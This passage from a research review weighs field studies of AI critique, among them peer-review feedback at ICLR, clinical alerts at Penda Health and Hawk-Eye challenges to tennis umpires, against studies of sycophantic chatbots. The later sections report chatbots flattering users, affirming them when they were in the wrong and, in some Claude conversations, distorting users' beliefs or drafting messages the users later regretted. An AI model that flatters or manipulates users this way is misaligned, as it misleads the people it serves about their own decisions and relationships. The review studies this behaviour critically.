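| Ideas edited | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| New ideas added | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Students edited significantly more ideas with the AI than with unaided reflection, but not significantly more than with the written prompts. Much of the benefit may therefore come from thinking about who would object, which people can do without an AI. The total number of changes did not differ significantly among the three groups.

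Some edits look like improvements. One student had proposed a chatbot that would answer any question online. After reading the AI's objection that older people might not use smartphones or computers, the student revised the design so that the chatbot would record the problem and pass the person to the city's call center. Few students made major changes of direction, however. No independent judge rated the finished designs, and the students' ratings of their own designs did not differ significantly by group.

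The students could also tell the AI which parts of the design to leave alone, and 11 of the 15 did so for ideas they already had. Several of these ideas involved using AI or a chatbot. This control also let students shield the ideas they were most attached to. Some became more confident because the AI had "tested" their ideas, although no real resident had seen them.

### Peer reviewers at an AI conference

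In a study by Liang, Zhang and Cao, GPT-4 critiqued scientists' own papers. About 57% of the scientists found the critiques helpful, and 82% found them more useful than comments from at least some human reviewers. These ratings don't measure whether the critiques improved the papers.

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025) ran a randomized trial of AI feedback on peer reviews for the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference. They randomly selected half of the 44,831 reviews for feedback. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked those reviews for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks, then sent reviewers private comments they could ignore.

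Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback from the system, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. This comparison slightly favors the feedback, because the system skipped reviews it classified as already good, while the control group included such reviews. Even if reviewers revised none of the selected reviews that received no feedback, they revised 22.4% of all selected reviews, 13 points above the control group's rate.

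Reviewers adopted only about 12,000 of the system's almost 70,000 individual suggestions, according to an estimate by another AI system.

Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, Thakkar and colleagues chose these 100 from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result may not hold for other revisions. Reviewers who revised after feedback also added 80 words on average, and the paper cites earlier research in which a review's length strongly biased people's ratings of it. The judges did not compare these revisions with the control group's, which may also have improved the reviews.

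Two examples from the trial show how a revision can be more specific without clearly being better. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of AI models. The AI pointed out that the paper already reported results for Llama 2, and the reviewer then asked about Llama 3. The new question was clearer, but the paper may not have needed that result. Another reviewer copied two questions from the AI's feedback word for word. They may have been good questions, but the review doesn't show whether the reviewer had thought about them or left the judgment to the AI.

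The feedback did not significantly change the acceptance rate, which was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for papers with none. Even a clear difference would not have shown that decisions improved, because nobody knows which papers deserved to be accepted. Authors wrote 6% longer replies to reviews in the feedback group. Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement, but longer replies are also more work for authors.

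### Clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training followed by a supervised internship. Penda's AI Consult tool, which runs on GPT-4o, checks what clinicians type into a patient's record but leaves every decision to them. A green mark means the AI found no problem, a yellow mark signals a concern that clinicians can choose to read, and a red alert interrupts them until they acknowledge it.

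Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda, which runs the clinics, had randomly assigned 57 clinicians to see the AI's alerts and 49 to work without them. A panel of 108 physicians, who knew nothing about the tool, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

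At first, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then made the tool faster, coached the clinicians who had it and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. Unresolved alerts fell to 20% of visits among clinicians with the AI but stayed at 40% among the others. During the first month, before most of this work, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The later improvement therefore reflects the AI, the coaching and the social pressure combined.

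The alerts did contain useful information, as the physicians' ratings show:

| AI's last signal on that part of the visit | Diagnostic error | Treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

Physicians found a treatment error in a third of the cases where the AI's last signal on treatment was green, so a clinician who treats green as approval would be overrelying on the AI. But physicians often disagreed with each other about what counted as an error, so some of these errors are matters of opinion.

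The physicians saw only the written record, and clinicians with the AI wrote longer notes. If a clinician listened to a child's chest but didn't write it down, the physicians might have counted it as an omission. Part of the improvement may therefore be in record keeping rather than care. The median visit was also longer with the AI, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

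Better ratings did not come with a clear benefit for patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the AI said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients responded. Patients' behavior after a visit can also be a misleading sign of quality. Only 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medication sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medication, perhaps because the first group had gotten the medicine they wanted.

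In a later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. This time, clinicians had no extra incentives to follow the alerts. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included patients returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or being harmed by a missed diagnosis.

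Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences among clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

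As in the first study, experts gave better ratings to records from clinicians who had the AI. Across 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high. The paper describes blinding for the judgments of treatment failure but not for the ratings of records. The trial also found no improvement in several specific decisions, including antibiotic prescriptions for fever and diagnoses of high blood pressure, which is another reason to suspect that some of the gain was in the notes rather than the decisions.

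The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 72% of cases. Outright rejections can account for at most a third of these, so clinicians must have followed part of the advice in many of them. Since the alerts were usually right, underreliance seems to have been a bigger problem than overreliance.

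The AI cost about four cents per patient, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. The experts attributed no serious adverse events to the AI, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

### Tennis umpires

People who know that a machine will check their work may do it differently. Professional tennis offers a way to measure this. In 2006, tournaments began letting players challenge an umpire's call using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. A stadium screen shows the result, and a wrong call is reversed in front of the crowd. Hawk-Eye doesn't give reasons, so it only loosely resembles a chatbot that objects to a plan, but researchers can use it to judge umpires' decisions with unusual precision.

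Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared 109 matches without challenges to 589 with them. Cameras had recorded where balls landed in both sets, so the researchers could check the umpires' first calls by the same standard.

| Errors per 100 balls landing within 100 mm of the line | Wrongly called "in" | Wrongly called "out" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
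| Without challenges | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| With challenges, umpires' first calls | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| With challenges, after corrections | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

Most of the improvement in final decisions came from the corrections. Umpires' first calls were not significantly more accurate with challenges, after adjustment for differences between matches. They were not less accurate either, so there is no sign that umpires took less care because they expected the machine to catch their mistakes.

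The kinds of mistakes changed. Umpires wrongly called "in" 8.6 percentage points more often when the ball landed up to 20 mm outside the line, and wrongly called "out" 4.1 points less often when it landed up to 20 mm inside. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, so after a reversal the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players may dispute that decision too. Umpires seem to have preferred wrong "in" calls, which were less awkward to have corrected. On serves that landed within 20 mm of the line, their error rate rose by 7.3 points.

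Tournaments did not adopt challenges at random. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments they observed both with and without challenges, the shift was smaller and no longer statistically significant. But they found that after a public reversal, umpires' later close calls in the same match moved away from the mistake they had just made. They cite two 2026 studies of baseball umpires with similar results.

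During Korom and colleagues' study at Penda, the share of visits in which the AI's first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned to write notes that didn't trigger alerts, especially after Penda began ranking them on how many alerts they left unresolved.

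### Why professionals may be able to use critique

Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credits AI Consult, which double-checks her work, and says she would have missed the problem on any other day. One story can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates several advantages that people in chatbot experiments often lack. The AI was checking one patient's record, and Njeri had the training to understand what the sound might mean, was responsible for the child, and could refer him.

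A person who asks a chatbot for objections to a plan has a decision to make, unlike most people who argue with one about a conspiracy theory. The chatbot may give her general warnings that she lacks the expertise to assess.

None of the field studies tested these advantages separately, but Penda's experience suggests that timing matters. With an earlier version of the tool, clinicians had to press a button to ask for feedback, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda also tried checking the record only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and were uncomfortable changing it. The final version checked each part of the record as soon as the clinician finished typing it.

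Both AI systems also held back minor objections. Penda reduced the number of red alerts about missing details in a patient's history, because clinicians may start to ignore alerts that appear too often. The ICLR system removed comments it classified as superficial or nitpicky.

Expertise and accountability are less reliable advantages. Penda's clinicians were trained to judge the alerts, but they often didn't fully follow good advice. Accountability seems to have made them respond to more alerts, but the umpires' results suggest it can also lead people to focus on avoiding the most embarrassing mistakes.

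### Business plans

*Evaluating Beyond the Screen*, a 2026 study, had 14 people at workshops in Maryland check business plans that an AI tool had helped them write. The tool linked each claim in a plan to what the entrepreneur had told it. Participants discussed the plans in pairs and then with the whole group, and drew on other people's knowledge to check claims they couldn't easily judge alone.

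The woman with the startup plan could check a chatbot's objections the same way. If one objection is that the firm depends on a single customer, someone who has worked in the industry may know whether that is normal for a young company. She should also ask for the critique before she gives notice, while she can still act on it.

An experiment on business plans could combine the strengths of the field studies. Researchers could randomly assign entrepreneurs to revise their plans with AI critique or to spend the same amount of time revising without it. Lenders could then rate the plans without knowing which had received AI critique, and the researchers could follow the businesses for several years. They would need both the ratings and the business outcomes, because critique might make a plan more convincing without making the business more likely to succeed.

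## Whether people choose and keep using an AI that challenges them

Penda Health built its AI critic into the patient record, so clinicians who had the tool could hardly avoid its criticism. People who use a chatbot at home can end the conversation, switch to a more agreeable chatbot or never ask for criticism. AI critique can improve their decisions only if they seek it and keep using it.

### Choosing among three chatbots

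In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 Americans try three versions of GPT-4o. One version was sycophantic, one was neutral, and one challenged users by questioning their views and offering counterarguments. Participants described a personal situation and exchanged three rounds of messages with each version, without knowing how the versions differed.

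When asked which version they would most like to continue with, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one. Between a fifth and a quarter chose the challenging one, as calculated from the published test statistic. Random choices would have given each version a third, so the preference for agreement is clear, but nearly half of the participants preferred a chatbot that didn't simply take their side.

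People who chose the challenging AI were more likely than those who chose the sycophantic one to say their choice gave the most objective advice. Those who chose the sycophantic AI more often said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they said their choice gave the most useful advice.

The researchers made the AI challenging by adding a hidden exchange in which a user asked it to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning. It then responded as if participants had asked for criticism, although they hadn't. People who do ask for objections may like them more. A conversation of only three rounds also favors the sycophantic AI, because people feel the comfort of agreement immediately but may not see the value of an objection until they act on their decision.

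### Three weeks with a challenging AI

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. They randomly assigned people to one of the three chatbots or to no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal topics, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something possibly unwise, so that uncritical support could do harm.

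| Outcome | Sycophantic AI compared with challenging AI | Sycophantic AI compared with neutral AI |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | Higher | Higher |
| Finding the conversation helpful | Higher | Higher |
| Intending to act on the AI's advice | Higher | Higher |
| Certainty about one's own view | Higher | No significant difference |
| Intellectual humility | Not compared in the article | No significant difference |

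People who used the challenging AI were less certain of their views than people who used the sycophantic one. Some loss of certainty was probably appropriate, given the topics, but the trial didn't measure whether people decided well. It also doesn't show whether three weeks of being challenged makes people humbler, because the article compares humility only between the sycophantic and neutral groups.

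People reported a weaker intention to follow the challenging AI's advice, but that advice may still have had as much influence or more. A sycophantic AI mostly tells people to do what they already had in mind, so few decisions change even if 90% of them follow its advice. If a challenging AI tells people to reconsider and only 30% do, it has affected far more decisions. Helpfulness ratings are a similarly poor measure of influence, because people may call a conversation helpful when it relieves their doubts.

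About 84% of participants with a chatbot completed all 12 sessions, with no significant difference among the three versions, including the challenging one. However, the researchers paid participants and added a $10 bonus for finishing. The trial therefore shows that people will tolerate a challenging AI for three weeks when paid, but not that they would keep using one without pay.

An agreeable AI may also make people less interested in criticism from others. In a separate study of 592 people, those who had just discussed a problem with the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had talked about it enough than those who had used the neutral AI (by 0.26 standard deviations). They also expected that it would take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand (by 0.18 standard deviations). These effects are small, and in the three-week trial the sycophantic AI did not reduce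 the time people spent with others.

### Trust and willingness to return

In 2026, *Science* published Cheng and colleagues' research on interpersonal disputes, with three experiments on 2,405 people, one experiment more than in the 2025 preprint. In all three, participants rated replies that affirmed the user's actions 9% to 15% higher in quality than replies that disapproved of them. They also trusted the affirming source more and were more willing to return to it. In the experiment where people discussed conflicts from their own lives, they rated their likelihood of using the AI again 13% higher when it affirmed their actions.

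The affirming replies reduced people's willingness to apologize or make amends by 28% and 21% in the two experiments with imagined disputes, and by 10% in the one with real conflicts. When participants wrote messages to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had read affirming replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read disapproving ones.

In the imagined disputes, most human judges had found the user in the wrong, so a greater willingness to apologize is an improvement by that standard. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts. The researchers told the disapproving AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Such an AI will persuade some people to apologize when they have done nothing wrong, a result much like a harmful reversal.

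That instruction also made the disapproving AI a harsher critic than most people would ask for. Given that, a 13% difference in willingness to return is fairly small. The experiments had no neutral AI for comparison, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

In the added experiment, some of the 801 participants were told that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the reply more when told it came from a person, but the label did not significantly change how much an affirming reply increased their sense of being right. Distrusting AI therefore seems to do little to reduce the effect of its flattery.

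### Less agreeable than usual, or more

Naveed and Fain found that people rated an ordinary chatbot better than one that put accuracy first. They also tested two versions that they had made more sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot, and people did not rate either one significantly more respectful, trustworthy or satisfying. This suggests that users may not always reward more agreement, although only about 50 people discussed policy with each version, so the study could have missed a modest preference for it. When a simulated user pressed the most sycophantic version, it finished with the right answer only 8.7% of the time, far less often than the ordinary chatbot.

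Conlon and Schwardmann found that people liked extra sycophancy slightly less. This finding is compatible with what Ibrahim and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues found, because the researchers compared different things.

| Study | More agreeable AI | Less agreeable AI | Which one people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | About as affirming as commercial chatbots | Disapproving | More agreeable |
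| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic | Neutral or challenging | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary | Accuracy first | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Sycophantic | Ordinary | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Extra sycophantic | Ordinary | Less agreeable, by a tiny margin |

Ordinary chatbots are already quite agreeable. Naveed and Fain found 72% to 80% agreement with users' stated views on three tests where an impartial model would score about 50%. Ibrahim and colleagues had to use a second AI step to remove validating language from their neutral version. The comparisons in the table fit the idea that people already get about as much agreement as they want. If so, a company would gain little approval by adding more agreement but could lose approval by making its chatbot neutral or critical.

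Obvious flattery can also put people off. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who found a chatbot obsequious tended to trust it less, while those who found it excited about their ideas tended to rate it higher. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes some users who noticed the flattery, stopped conversing with the AI and used it only for practical tasks.

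When people choose between two chatbot replies, they show only a weak preference for agreement. Developers use these choices to train chatbots. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to score how agreeable the replies were in three collections of such choices. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies from competing models, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 28% of cases, less agreeable in 20% and equally agreeable in 52%. Some of this preference is reasonable, because users are often right.

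When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, the results differed between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, people preferred the more agreeable reply 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, which sampled people from five countries to study their differing values, they preferred the more agreeable reply about 2 points less often. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena voters may pick whatever they personally like, while Community Alignment participants may have thought more about values. Developers may therefore be able to get ratings that favor correction by changing whom they ask and how.

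### Liking, influence and benefit

People can misjudge which AI influences them more. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 British adults discuss a topic, such as higher taxes for the rich, with a version of GPT-5 that argued for or against it. Participants found the AI more competent, trustworthy and persuasive when it shared their opinion, but they changed their opinions more when it disagreed.

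Part of that difference may be regression to the mean, since a disagreeing AI also pulls people toward the middle of the scale. The experiment had no group without AI, so we can't tell how much. Even so, an organization that chose its AI critic by asking staff which was most persuasive could easily choose the one that agreed with them.

An AI that influences people doesn't necessarily help them either. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, people became less confident in 13.9% of conversations with the accuracy-first chatbot and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one, but the topics had no right answers, so the study couldn't show whether the doubt was justified. People changed their opinions about equally often with every version. In the email task, people who used the accuracy-first chatbot lengthened their drafts by about 15 words, compared with 9 for the ordinary one, without a detectable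 gain in quality. The accuracy advantage came from tests with a simulated user, so the study doesn't show that real users learned more from the chatbot they liked less.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, from one week in December 2025, for signs that the AI might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Users gave conversations with these signs a thumbs-up more often than usual. In a few cases, people sent a partner or relative a message the AI had drafted, and then wrote things such as "I regretted it instantly."

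Such cases appeared in only about 0.02% of conversations, but the researchers could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. Most users who had apparently adopted false beliefs with the AI's encouragement expressed no regret. Asking users again later would therefore catch some mistakes that a thumbs-up rating misses, but not those that users never recognize.

### How opinions change with repeated use

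People's initial preference for a warm chatbot can shrink with use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied 2,028 British adults who talked with an AI every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the AI's internal activity to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. They rated both about equally helpful throughout.

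If people got used to disagreement in the same way, a single-session study would overstate how much they dislike an AI that challenges them. But Kirk and colleagues varied the AI's warmth, not its agreement with users. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, people who used the sycophantic AI felt increasingly understood by it and kept rating it more helpful than other participants rated their versions. The appeal of agreement may last longer than the appeal of warmth, or it may take more than 12 sessions to fade.

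Continued use does not prove that an AI benefits people. People who used the warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended (by 6 points), even as they came to find the AI less engaging. Four weeks of use did not detectably improve their psychological or social health.

The AI's behavior can also change with use. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Dana Calacci, who studies the social effects of AI, says in the Scientific American article *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model. Ibrahim and colleagues reset their chatbots' memory after every conversation, which removed one possible cause of this change from their trial. If the woman with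 the startup plan asks a chatbot to be critical and it keeps storing information about her hopes, its later criticism may be weaker than she expects.

### What long studies have not measured

Longer studies of chatbot use have focused on well-being and dependence. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) studied the well-being of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking with AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed up with participants a year after a five-week experiment to learn what predicted problematic use. Neither study measured whether people made better decisions.

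No long study has yet measured the quality of people's own decisions after months of AI critique. The Penda studies come closest, because clinicians received AI critique over many visits and experts rated their decisions. But the tool was part of their job, and they couldn't swap it for a more agreeable one. Over time, people might learn to find the flaws in their plans themselves, leave that work to the AI, or start to ignore it if it always objects.

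Researchers could study this by giving people who want criticism either a challenging or a neutral chatbot for six months. Participants would be free to change its style or stop using it, and would not be paid to continue. Each month they would estimate the chances of events that researchers could later check, such as finishing a project on time or staying within a budget. At the end, they would make a final set without AI. The researchers would also need estimates from people who had given up on the challenging chatbot, because those who kept using it might already have been good at taking criticism.
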